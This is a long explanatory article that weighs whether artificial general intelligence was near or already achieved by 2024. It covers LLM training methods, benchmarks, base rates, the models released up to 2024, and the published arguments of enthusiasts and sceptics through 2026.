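# Was artificial general intelligence already near or largely achieved by 2024? The arguments, the base rates and the evidence

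## What the claim says and what existed at the end of 2024

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad, roughly human-level ability across cognitive tasks, unlike a program that can only play chess or only translate. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that the term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks. Nobody has settled how much ability, across how many tasks, counts as AGI.

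By the end of 2024 some researchers held that AGI already existed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that the chatbots of that year had the most important parts of it. In December 2024 Vahid Kazemi of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in a post that his field had achieved AGI (quoted in *Have We Achieved General AI*, 2024). Others thought that the same kind of machine still fell short, but that science had solved the hard problems and only engineering remained. A third group thought that engineering could not close the gap. In June 2024 ARC Prize (2024), a competition for open research on AGI, announced that progress had stalled for lack of new ideas.

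### Large language models and how developers train them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then tune to answer, reason or act. The network consists of layers of simple processing nodes, and each connection between nodes has an adjustable strength, called a weight. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), each layer transforms it, and the last layer predicts the next token. To write a paragraph, the model adds the predicted token to the text and repeats the process. In training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely.

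This first stage is pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, it takes billions or trillions of examples and keeps tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. The results are oddly predictable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from the formula

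L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power that goes into training, c is a floor that no amount of computing removes, and a and b are constants (b is negative, so loss falls as C grows). OpenAI fitted the curve to smaller models, which it had trained in the same way with up to 10,000 times less computing power than GPT-4, and the forecast came out very close. Curves of this kind gave people a reason to expect that more of the same would go on working. They forecast loss, though, and loss is not a list of abilities; OpenAI conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict.

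Pre-training only teaches a model to continue text, so developers train it further to answer questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect human judgements of the model's outputs, train a second model to imitate those judgements, and use the second model's scores as rewards. This tuning changes how a model responds more than what it knows. GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions before and after it.

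The third kind of training came into wide use only in late 2024. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training language models, named it "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A program that checks the answer replaces the model that imitates human taste, so the LLM earns a reward only when its mathematical answer is correct or its text follows an instruction that software can test. This requires tasks with checkable answers, so mathematics and code benefited first.

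Abram Demski, debating with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), explains why the order of these stages matters. A model trained only to predict text can at best match what people write down in quantity. Human feedback raises that limit to what people can recognise as good, which is higher because judging a proof is easier than finding one. Automatic checking raises it further because the model can learn from its own successful attempts without a person in the loop. Demski expects some of the skill gained on checkable tasks to carry over to other tasks, though how much is a separate question.

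An LLM that has learned in this way to work through a problem at length before answering is called a reasoning model, and the working it writes out is called a chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a reasoning model with an ordinary one, using a riddle about something dark that lives high up until somebody grinds it and stays dry until somebody drowns it. The ordinary model immediately answered that it was a sugar cube and invented reasons why that fitted. The reasoning model considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

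### Learning from the prompt

LLMs can also learn a task from the text a user gives them, with no further training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied this in-context learning in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They kept its weights fixed and gave it only an instruction ("zero-shot"), an instruction and one worked example ("one-shot"), or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Across many tasks, larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones did.

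This was a real change, because earlier systems needed thousands of labelled examples and new training for every new task. Much of the case for calling LLMs "general" depends on this change. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from its training.

In-context learning is also temporary, unlike continual learning, the lasting improvement that a person gets from months in a job. OpenAI stated that GPT-4 did not learn from experience, and Anthropic noted in *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) that Claude could not remember earlier conversations unless the user pasted them back in.

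### Benchmarks and base rates

Two kinds of evidence recur in arguments about AGI. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of them correctly, up from 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Such scores are easy to compare but hard to interpret. Test questions can leak into the training data. OpenAI found parts of one well-known collection in GPT-4's training data and left that test out of its results. Even without leakage, a score may overstate what the model can do. Someone who passes a bar exam can usually do much of a lawyer's other work, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, despite their enthusiasm, warn that this inference fails for a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and usefulness at work.

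The other is the base rate, which is how often something happens in comparable cases. If two out of twenty similar forecasts came true, then 10% is a sensible starting probability for the next one, to be adjusted using evidence about that particular case. The hard part is choosing the comparable cases, called the reference class. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car. The claims of 2024 start with a low probability if they are grouped with forecasts like that one, and a good deal higher if they are grouped with forecasts that AI would pass some particular exam within a few years.

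### The leading systems

Four releases mark the path to the end of 2024.

- March 2023: GPT-4, from OpenAI. It accepted images as well as text and scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had been in the bottom 10%. In competitive programming it was still below the 5th percentile, and it made up facts.
- March 2024: the Claude 3 family (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), from Anthropic. These models were good at calling outside software tools and could take in 200,000 tokens at a time. Opus was the first model in a year to beat GPT-4 consistently on published scores, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, pointed out. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it got about 50%, against 60–80% for experts in the field.
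- September 2024: o1, from OpenAI, at first as a preview. This was the first widely available reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that it solved 74% of the problems in a hard high-school mathematics competition with one attempt at each; GPT-4o, the company's earlier general model, solved 12%. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning, and rose again when the model had longer to think.
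- 20 December 2024: o3, from OpenAI. The company announced it and let selected safety researchers apply to test it, but the public had to wait until 2025. Its most striking result was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to defeat memorisation, where it scored 75.7% and GPT-4o had managed 5%.

Claude 3 improved on GPT-4 without changing the method as much as o1 later did. With o1, developers could scale the time a model spent thinking, in addition to scaling its training. The gain was uneven from the start, since people did not prefer o1's preview version to GPT-4o for some kinds of writing.

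### Why the exact date matters

A cut-off of August 2024 would exclude both o1 and o3. The remaining models were built on text prediction and human feedback, and ARC Prize had said of them in June that new ideas were needed. Six months later it tested o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) calls the result a genuine breakthrough and adds that nobody could have got it by giving GPT-4 more computing power. On this account, it was wrong to say in August that all the ideas were in place, because one more important idea had arrived by the end of December.

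That depends, however, on when an idea begins to exist. *Tulu 3* acknowledges earlier work that had used checkable rewards for mathematics alone. ARC Prize, which guessed that o3 worked by searching through possible lines of reasoning, recalls that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hinted at research on this kind of search in June 2023. If a research programme inside a laboratory counts, the idea behind o1 was around while GPT-4 was new and what came in between was engineering, but the date is September 2024 if an idea has to work at scale first. In any case, the method spread quickly afterwards. By the day of the o3 announcement, Willison could list similar models from Google and from the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek.

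The cut-off hardly matters to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim, because they had declared AGI achieved a year earlier. Kazemi's claim depends on it a little, because he thought the case had already been made but that o1 made it clearer.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that AGI was near or largely achieved by 2024 can mean three things. The achieved reading is that systems existing by then were already AGI. The ideas reading is that every essential idea for AGI existed, so only scale and engineering remained. The nearness reading is that AGI was only a few years away, whether or not it still needed new ideas. People switch between these readings without noticing, and an argument for one often does not support another.

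Self-driving cars show that a technology can be far from finished even when the ideas behind it exist. A commenter on the forum post *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)* recalls that successful tests in the early 2000s made the problem feel practically solved. The commenter estimates that almost twenty years later, the cars had gone from driving well 99% of the time to 99.9%, which still wasn't enough. AGI could likewise take decades to make reliable, even if everything essential was known in 2024.

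Demski makes the opposite case. He grants that the LLMs he knows do poorly on truly novel tasks and need far more data than people do, so he does not think the existing recipe is complete. But developers changed the recipe twice in two years, with human feedback in November 2022 and verifiable rewards in September 2024, and he expects them to change it again when they get stuck. If new ideas arrive quickly, AGI can be close even while one is missing. Benson-Tilsen reports that Demski puts the probability of self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50%.

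Under a single definition of AGI, the achieved reading settles the other two, because if AGI existed, the ideas for it existed too, and it was no longer on its way. In practice, people use different definitions. *AGI in sight*, a forum post from February 2023, maintained that general AIs were already here but not yet powerful enough to be "True AGIs". Someone can accept that GPT-4 was general in the sense that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig intend, and still believe that a machine able to do any office job is thirty years off and needs a crucial idea no one has had yet. So showing that AGI was achieved under a low threshold doesn't show whether the ideas for a higher one existed or how soon it would be met.

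The two readings therefore need different evidence. Testing whether AGI had been achieved requires a definition and then measurement. Two people who agree on every test score can still disagree about AGI if they define it differently, and more scores cannot settle that disagreement. Testing whether AGI was near also requires a definition, but above all it requires a date and resolution criteria, the written conditions under which a forecasting question counts as settled. "A few years" is too vague. If it means five, the claim runs until the end of 2029, so events so far could confirm it but could not refute it.

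The ideas reading is the hardest to test because it depends on whether AGI would have followed if research had stopped producing new ideas on 31 December 2024 while chips, data and engineering kept improving. Nobody can observe that scenario, so one can only look at later advances and judge which were larger or more careful versions of something already known. The case of o1 suggests that honest people will disagree about this.

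Two years later, in December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. At the start of the year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed mathematics requiring novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September, the company suggested that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) found researchers as divided over the term as before.

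## The view that AI was already generally intelligent

The view that AGI had already been achieved goes back at least to the first months of ChatGPT. *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don’t call it that)* makes the case by listing what AI could do. It had reached the 52nd percentile on the SAT, the American college entrance test, and scored slightly below average on an IQ test. It could write programs, draw, compose music and play Diplomacy, a board game based on negotiation. The author thought the Diplomacy result was notable for being so unexciting, since it took no new technique and no record-breaking model. The author therefore proposed a rule of thumb that a large laboratory willing to spend enough on a task can reach average human performance with the techniques it already has.

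The author conceded that the rule is unfalsifiable, because one can always blame a failure on too little money. A more serious problem is that different programs achieved these feats. The author answered that a laboratory could probably combine several models into one robot and have it do a minimum-wage job, but that laboratories had more profitable things to do. A commenter replied that AI methods that solve general problems are very different from methods that solve them after a team of the world's best engineers has worked on each problem for months or years. In the second case, much of the generality comes from the engineers.

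ChatGPT was different because it would accept any request. When another commenter gave it three, it explained well enough how to make a peanut butter sandwich, but it got the sum of 237 and 465 wrong at every attempt, and its laundry instructions never mentioned opening the washing machine.

### One model, many tasks

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig published their essay in October 2023, and they rested their case on single models. They listed five ways in which the leading LLMs of that year were general:

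- Topics. The training text covers anything people have written about online.
- Tasks. One model answers questions, summarises, translates, writes stories, handles customer support and calls on other software.
- Modalities. The popular models take images as well as text, some take audio and video, and engineers have connected a few to robots. In principle any kind of sensor or motor would do.
- Languages. Models converse in dozens of languages and translate between pairs for which the training data held no example translations.
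- Instructability. Models learn new tasks in context.

The argument depends mostly on the last item. The designers of a narrow system choose its tasks in advance, even if there are a hundred of them. In-context learning lets a model take on any task a user can describe, including ones its designers never thought of. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that this ability separates general from narrow intelligence and that the models of 2023 had it.

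They compared these models to the ENIAC of 1945, which is considered the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could follow sequential, looping and conditional instructions. Earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer could not. ENIAC keeps that status even though it was slow and unreliable by later standards. They expected people to look back on ChatGPT and its rivals in the same way "decades from now", but admitted that the models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. In their view, fixing every flaw, including the ones people share, would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project.

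The comparison is too favorable to LLMs in one respect. Mathematicians can prove that a machine with loops and conditional instructions can run any program, given enough time and memory. There is no such proof that an LLM can do whatever you describe to it, so somebody has to test it on the tasks.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a testable claim. They wrote that a leading model performs competently at almost any information task that humans can do, that people can pose and answer in natural language, and that has "quantifiable performance". Marcus (2023), writing with the computer scientist Ernest Davis in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, called this obviously untrue. Marcus's nine-year-old child was better than an LLM at multiplying five-digit numbers, a task that meets all three conditions and so counts against the claim. Marcus and Davis also mentioned cross-examining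 a hostile witness. That is a less clear counterexample, because nobody has a good way to score a cross-examination, so it arguably fails the third condition. That condition excludes the tasks that are hardest to benchmark, which make up much of professional work.

More broadly, Marcus and Davis complained that the essay had lowered the standard for AGI. A year earlier, Marcus had drawn up criteria for AGI with the help of Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term. The criteria included reliability, and the LLMs of 2023 could not reliably follow the rules of chess or obey an instruction not to make things up. When Marcus and Davis asked Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, about the essay, he answered politely but, by their account, agreed with them about the standard.

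They also objected to the claim that the "most important parts" of AGI already existed. Nobody knows which parts are most important until somebody has built the whole, and they thought it more likely that several fundamental changes of approach were still to come. This is also a good point against the ideas reading. Their analogy with graphics chips is weaker. Engineers designed those chips for video games and later found that they could train neural networks, and nobody calls the chips intelligent for that. But somebody had to write new software for each new use of the chips, whereas an LLM will attempt a new task when a user types a sentence.

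### Why others would not say so

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig offered four reasons why so few experts agreed that AGI was already here: scepticism about the metrics, loyalty to rival theories of intelligence, a belief that humans or living things are special, and worry about what AGI would do to the economy.

They had some sympathy with the first. People assume that a fluent answer comes from an intelligent speaker, and a test becomes less useful once developers train for it. They also argued that bad scoring makes progress look more sudden than it is. If a test contains only five-digit sums and gives no partial credit, small models score zero and a large enough model suddenly gets most of them right. If the test also includes shorter sums and gives credit for each correct digit, scores rise gradually with model size. This is slightly at odds with their sharp distinction between narrow and general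 systems. The two are consistent if the distinction concerns what a model can attempt and the gradual improvement concerns how well it does, but then the label "general" gives little indication of how well a model performs.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig criticized the rival theory that intelligence needs explicit symbols and rules. The linguist Noam Chomsky had written that LLMs have "ineradicable defects", and Marcus has long argued that neural networks need symbol manipulation added to them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig replied that neural networks learn symbolic representations without help, and that a network can approximate any function a computer can compute. The second claim shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it.

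They distinguished prescriptive criticisms, which require an AGI to have a certain construction as well as pass the test, from empirical criticisms, which predict that some method won't work. They rejected prescriptive criticisms because passing the test should be enough, and if it isn't, people should amend the test. An empirical criticism is refuted if a system built with that method passes a well-constructed test. This position is fair, but it also means that whenever they admit a test was too easy to prove anything, they should propose a harder one.

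The other two reasons concern motives. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wanted to separate intelligence from consciousness, which nobody knows how to measure (asking the model doesn't help, because its answer depends on how developers tuned it). They also suggested that AGI would have been more welcome in the 1950s, when Americans shared the gains from new technology more widely. That may be true, but a claim can be false even if people have bad motives for denying it. Marcus and Davis, who had given technical grounds for their doubts, found this part of the essay condescending.

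### The argument in *Nature*

The fullest academic version of the claim appeared in February 2026, when *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. It ran under the title "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". An account by Erika Johnson for their university and the quotations in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on a news site for philosophers, give the steps:

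1. A generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It needs breadth, across fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and it needs depth, meaning strong performance within them.
2. Humans have general intelligence. (Some people think that nothing does. The four set that view aside.)
3. There is no exact threshold, but there are clear cases. A person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.
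4. General intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. It does not require a brain like ours, or superhuman ability.
5. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. The same standard should apply to machines.
6. By that standard current LLMs do well enough. So if individual humans have general intelligence, LLMs have it too.

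The evidence for the last step comes in three tiers. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier is gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. According to the comment, LLMs have reached the lower two.

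Much of this evidence came too late to support a claim about 2024. The Turing-test result that accompanied the authors' discussions is from March 2025 and concerned GPT-4.5, a later model. AI systems first reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. By December 2024, GPT-4 had met the lowest tier, and o1's results in competition mathematics had met part of the middle one.

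The authors also hold that "we credit individual people with general intelligence on the basis of much weaker evidence" than LLMs now supply. If they are right, the medals aren't needed as evidence, and adequate conversation on many subjects might already be enough. In that case AGI arrived in 2023 or earlier, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said. Accepting this standard leaves little reason to date AGI as late as 2026, though anyone who finds the earlier date absurd has a reason to doubt the standard.

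The critics mostly disputed steps four and five. Daniel Story, in the discussion at Daily Nous, pointed out that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do and then dismisses the demand for a body as "anthropocentric". Moving about and handling objects takes a good deal of cognition, so a machine that cannot do it seems to fall short of the definition. The authors argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not make him less intelligent. Story replies that such an alien might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent as the comment defines it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, finds a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

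Tim Maudlin objected to relying on behaviour. He argued that an enormous table of stored answers could in principle produce every correct reply, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. When we see a person solve a problem, we also know that a human brain did it, and he thought this knowledge rightly affects what we conclude. Similarly, he said, a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not in a shop where you know somebody has been putting out convincing fakes. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, made a related complaint in a letter to *Nature*, arguing that minds and language models are not directly comparable, so the symmetry between them is fictitious.

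Maudlin's point is that the way a machine came about affects how much a passed test proves. This doesn't fit neatly into the division between prescriptive and empirical criticism, because it can leave open how an AGI has to work. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept something very like it when they discount exam results because of how developers train models. The table is a poor likeness of an LLM, which could never store an answer to every possible question. But stored answers and familiar patterns might explain some of a good score, and we can't tell how much from the score alone.

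### The published reply

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published in *Nature*, argues that benchmark scores are weak evidence of AGI. The term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. A benchmark isolates one narrow skill from the complications of real settings, so a high score is limited evidence of how a system will do when the situation is new or the goal changes. Developers also have a financial interest in the scores, and some train on material that closely resembles the tests.

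They gave two examples of performance that only looks sound. In medical studies, models still answered accurately after researchers removed inputs essential to the question, and their answers became unstable when the questions changed slightly. This suggests that the answers came from something other than medical reasoning. In the other example, researchers asked people and LLMs to judge the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give a confident verdict even when the prompt mentioned the uncertainty.

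This second example is more damaging to the comment in *Nature* because the difference shows up in behaviour. We can count it without knowing how anyone thinks or taking a view on symbols or brains.

They also accused Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. The accusation is only partly fair. "Almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" is a demanding definition, and a common one, but Chen and colleagues then loosen it by treating conversation and exam results as sufficient evidence that a model meets it. Some of the economic evidence in the reply consists of 2023 estimates of how many job tasks LLMs could do. Those estimates are old for an argument about the models of 2026, but reasonably current for one about 2024.

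The comment answers several other objections in advance, with mixed success. Some critics say that LLMs lack a model of the world. The comment replies that having one only means being able to say what would happen if things were different, which LLMs can do. Another objection is that LLMs have no goals of their own. The comment replies that an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers, but only when asked, would still count as intelligent. Will Conner thought this missed the point, because general intelligence may require forming new goals in a new situation and pursuing them as it changes. An oracle that does neither might be intelligent in a narrower way. The comment gives reasons for distinguishing intelligence from autonomy, but little in them seems likely to persuade someone who holds Conner's view.

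### Passing the bar exam without being a lawyer

GPT-4 did well on the simulated bar exam, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig agreed that such models were "of course not fully qualified" to be lawyers. Both sides have to explain how a model could do well on the exam without being qualified for the job.

Those who think AI was already generally intelligent can point out that most people can't practise law either. A nurse or a carpenter has general intelligence without being able to argue a case in court, and Chen and colleagues say that no individual masters every field. So the absence of a working AI lawyer in 2024 does not by itself refute the claim.

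The gap between exam results and job performance needs explaining, though, because the two usually go together among people. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig blame training narrowly tuned to the test questions. By their own rule, the remedy is a better test, perhaps one with a muddled client, missing documents and facts that change halfway through. Until a model passes something like that, the exam result is weak evidence of legal competence, and the other exam results may be weak evidence too. Marcus and Davis made this complaint when they pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many law exams GPT-4 had trained on.

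Invented court cases are a further difficulty. Chen and colleagues reply that humans have false memories and often assert them with confidence. That is true, but a commenter in the same discussion observed that a philosophy professor can say roughly which of their answers are shaky, and expected the professor's mistakes to cluster there. The commenter thought nobody can predict where an LLM's mistakes will be. The news-source experiment also suggests this. For legal work, knowing where errors are likely matters at least as much as the number of errors, because a lawyer who knows that their memory is weak on some point looks it up.

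Critics also complain that LLMs need far more data than people do to learn. The comment replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is a good reply about slow learning, but it doesn't address a failure to retain anything from one day to the next. A new lawyer who has passed the exam still knows little about the work and learns it over a few years in an office. GPT-4 did not learn from experience, so it was closer to a trainee who retains nothing. Its users could put notes into the prompt, which helped somewhat but was a poor substitute for remembering earlier work.

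The example also poses a problem for the sceptics. If "robust competence under novelty" means doing a lawyer's whole job, most people don't have it. If it means coping with unfamiliar situations about as well as an ordinary person, someone has to specify which situations count and how much failure is allowed, because ordinary people cope badly with many of them. Without those limits, sceptics can always cite another failure as evidence against general intelligence, just as enthusiasts can always cite another exam as evidence for it.

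The view that AI was already generally intelligent by 2024 holds up as a claim about range, since a single model could make a reasonable attempt at a very wide variety of tasks, including legal ones. It holds up much less well as a claim that the model could do the work of a person with the same exam results.

### The declarations of September 2026

The best-known announcements of AGI came almost two years after the 2024 cut-off. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met their definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived.

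Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman the same thing in March, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* The test in that conversation was whether an AI could create a company worth a billion dollars. Huang thought it already could, and TechSpot noted his qualification that nobody had said the company must last forever. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he gave no definition in September, and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which buys its chips, in February.

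Brockman's meaning is less clear. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web maintains that Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's charter, as Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* quotes it, refers instead to autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. These are different standards, and neither sets a passing threshold. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

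Still, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman guessed that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" would turn out to be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the one after. None of his candidates was from 2024. He recalled that in 2022, when GPT-4 had just finished training, it was obvious to him from the first conversation that it would change the world. Yet in the spring of 2026, he still said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI".

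Others who concluded in 2026 that AGI had arrived used a similar threshold. *AGI is Here*, a forum post from that February, asks whether a system can think, plan, achieve goals and make a meaningful attempt at most human tasks. Its author thought that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 could, or very nearly could, and called them "minimum viable AGI". The 2025 models had been worse on all four counts, which made the label harder to defend for them. The post does not mention 2024 models.

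All this is compatible with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view, since they predicted that recognition would lag and never adopted "most people's threshold" themselves. Neither Brockman nor Huang said where that threshold lies, so nobody can tell how far below it o1 or o3 fell. But the delay is a problem for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's explanation of why people would not call the models of 2023 AGI. Brockman has spent a decade building neural networks and has no obvious attachment to symbolic AI or to the idea of human uniqueness. He may have had a commercial reason for caution, because the definition of AGI was part of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft until recently, as his interviewer at Stratechery remarked. The simpler explanation is that he thought the models of 2024 weren't good enough yet.

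He also said at the launch that AGI had come "in bits and pieces", according to Fortune (2026), rather than in the one big moment he once expected. Some of those pieces could therefore date from 2024 or earlier.

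## The view that the hard problems were solved and engineering remained

Someone can believe that AGI has not arrived but that the difficult part is over. Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, expressed this view on 14 May 2022 when he wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The Next Web reprinted the thread.

He was answering an opinion piece on the same site about Gato, a system he had helped to build. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato as a single neural network trained to do hundreds of tasks, from producing text to controlling a robot arm. The opinion piece compared it to a games console that stores 600 games. On this view, Gato had many narrow skills, whereas a general intelligence could learn to do something new without being trained for it beforehand.

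The rest of De Freitas's thread is more modest than the slogan, which makes it sound as though developers only had to buy more chips. He wrote that models still had to become bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, and that they needed smarter memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". Solving these "scaling challenges" would deliver AGI, he wrote, but it required research. His example was S4, a network design that copes better with very long sequences. He thought nobody needed more philosophy about symbols, because large networks could create and use symbols without help.

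Some of this probably isn't scale. S4 is a different kind of network from Gato's, so a bigger Gato would not contain it. If a new design for memory counts as scaling, so do most discoveries in the field, and it is hard to imagine what could refute the ideas reading. If it doesn't count, de Freitas was asking for new ideas in the same thread in which he declared the game over. Marcus, replying at the time, credited him with knowing that size alone would not be enough, but objected that Gato still combined brilliance with complete incomprehension. He said that a child who routinely made such errors would need a neurologist.

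### From six months per obstacle to "we know how"

De Freitas gave no date. The staff of Conjecture, an AI company concerned with safety, did so in February 2023 when they wrote *AGI in sight*. They saw a significant probability of AGI in less than five years, which means before February 2028. Five years earlier, they recalled, there had been many obstacles. Since then researchers had produced capable game-playing agents, reliable models for images and speech, better robots, and AI that beat people at nearly any task for which somebody had bothered to define a benchmark. They could think of no remaining obstacle that would survive more than six months of effort. (Their sentence has one negative too many, but this is clearly what they meant.)

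The six months begin when somebody makes a serious effort, so an obstacle that nobody has started on could last for years without contradicting the claim. They also asked readers to say whether they saw any major obstacles, but not to say what these were, so there was no list to check. One commenter, who expected AGI in only eight or nine years, still thought the six-month claim was absurd.

In the part of the post about safety, Conjecture's staff wrote that LLMs constantly make things up and that nobody knew how to stop this at scale. They treated this as a danger of AGI, but anyone who includes reliability in the definition, as Marcus does, will also count it as an obstacle to AGI, and one that much effort had already failed to remove. They also wrote that no one could predict AI capabilities, which is a reason for alarm but is hard to reconcile with a six-month limit on every remaining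 problem.

By late 2024 the heads of the leading companies were saying similar things. In September, the month OpenAI released o1, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published an essay called "The Intelligence Age". Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes its central claim: "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." According to VentureBeat, Altman admitted that many details were still open but thought it a mistake to get distracted by any one of them. In November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* that we were "rapidly running out of truly convincing blockers". Judging by eye from recent progress, Amodei thought AI would get there by 2026 or 2027, though he thought it still possible that it wouldn't happen in 100 years.

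The best-known statement of this view came on 5 January 2025, when Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He expected that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. He gave no date for AGI itself, as VentureBeat (2025) pointed out. It is also unclear which definition he meant by "traditionally", since Time took it to mean the standard in OpenAI's charter and VentureBeat took it to mean the looser standard of being smarter than humans.

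Taken at face value, this sentence states the ideas reading, and Altman could see unreleased research. He also headed a company that needed a great deal of capital, as the same post says. He hedged the claim, writing that there was "still so much we don't know" and that he expected more twists and turns. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he described the least likely part of the work as finished and expected the insights behind GPT-4 and o3 to "take us very far", which may or may not mean all the way to AGI.

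His February 2025 post "Three Observations" gives more of the reasoning. Altman (2025) proposed that the intelligence of a model is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it:

intelligence ≈ k · log(resources)

where k is a constant. On this formula, each equal step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last one, say, but the steps never stop coming. Altman added that the price of a given level of AI was falling about tenfold a year and that the economic value of each further step grew very steeply, so investors would have reason to go on paying. The argument needs the money to keep growing. It also needs the quantity that rises with the logarithm to be the one that AGI requires, whereas scaling curves mostly forecast loss.

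Amodei has kept to a similar view. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that "powerful AI" might come in as little as one to two years. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei*, he said that "we are near the end of the exponential".

### James Betker's schedule

These statements contain little detail. James Betker, a researcher at OpenAI, provided more in a June 2024 blog post that divides the problem into parts and gives a timeline for most of them.

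Betker thought that general intelligence combines three things. The first is a way of observing and acting in a complex environment, which usually means a body. The second is a world model, which lets an agent judge quickly what will happen next; people call this intuition, or "system 1". The third is slow, deliberate reasoning, or "system 2". An agent with all of them can run a cycle:

1. It takes an objective and reasons about ways to reach it, using its world model to predict how each would go.
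2. It picks the best idea, makes a plan and acts.
3. It compares the result with what it expected and, where necessary, corrects its world model.
4. It changes the plan and starts again.

Betker defines an AGI as an agent that can keep this up coherently over long periods and so attempt any objective. It doesn't have to succeed, since some objectives are too hard. This standard is lower than OpenAI's in one way, because OpenAI's requires an AI to do most valuable work better than people, but higher in another, because Betker was thinking of a machine that can move about.

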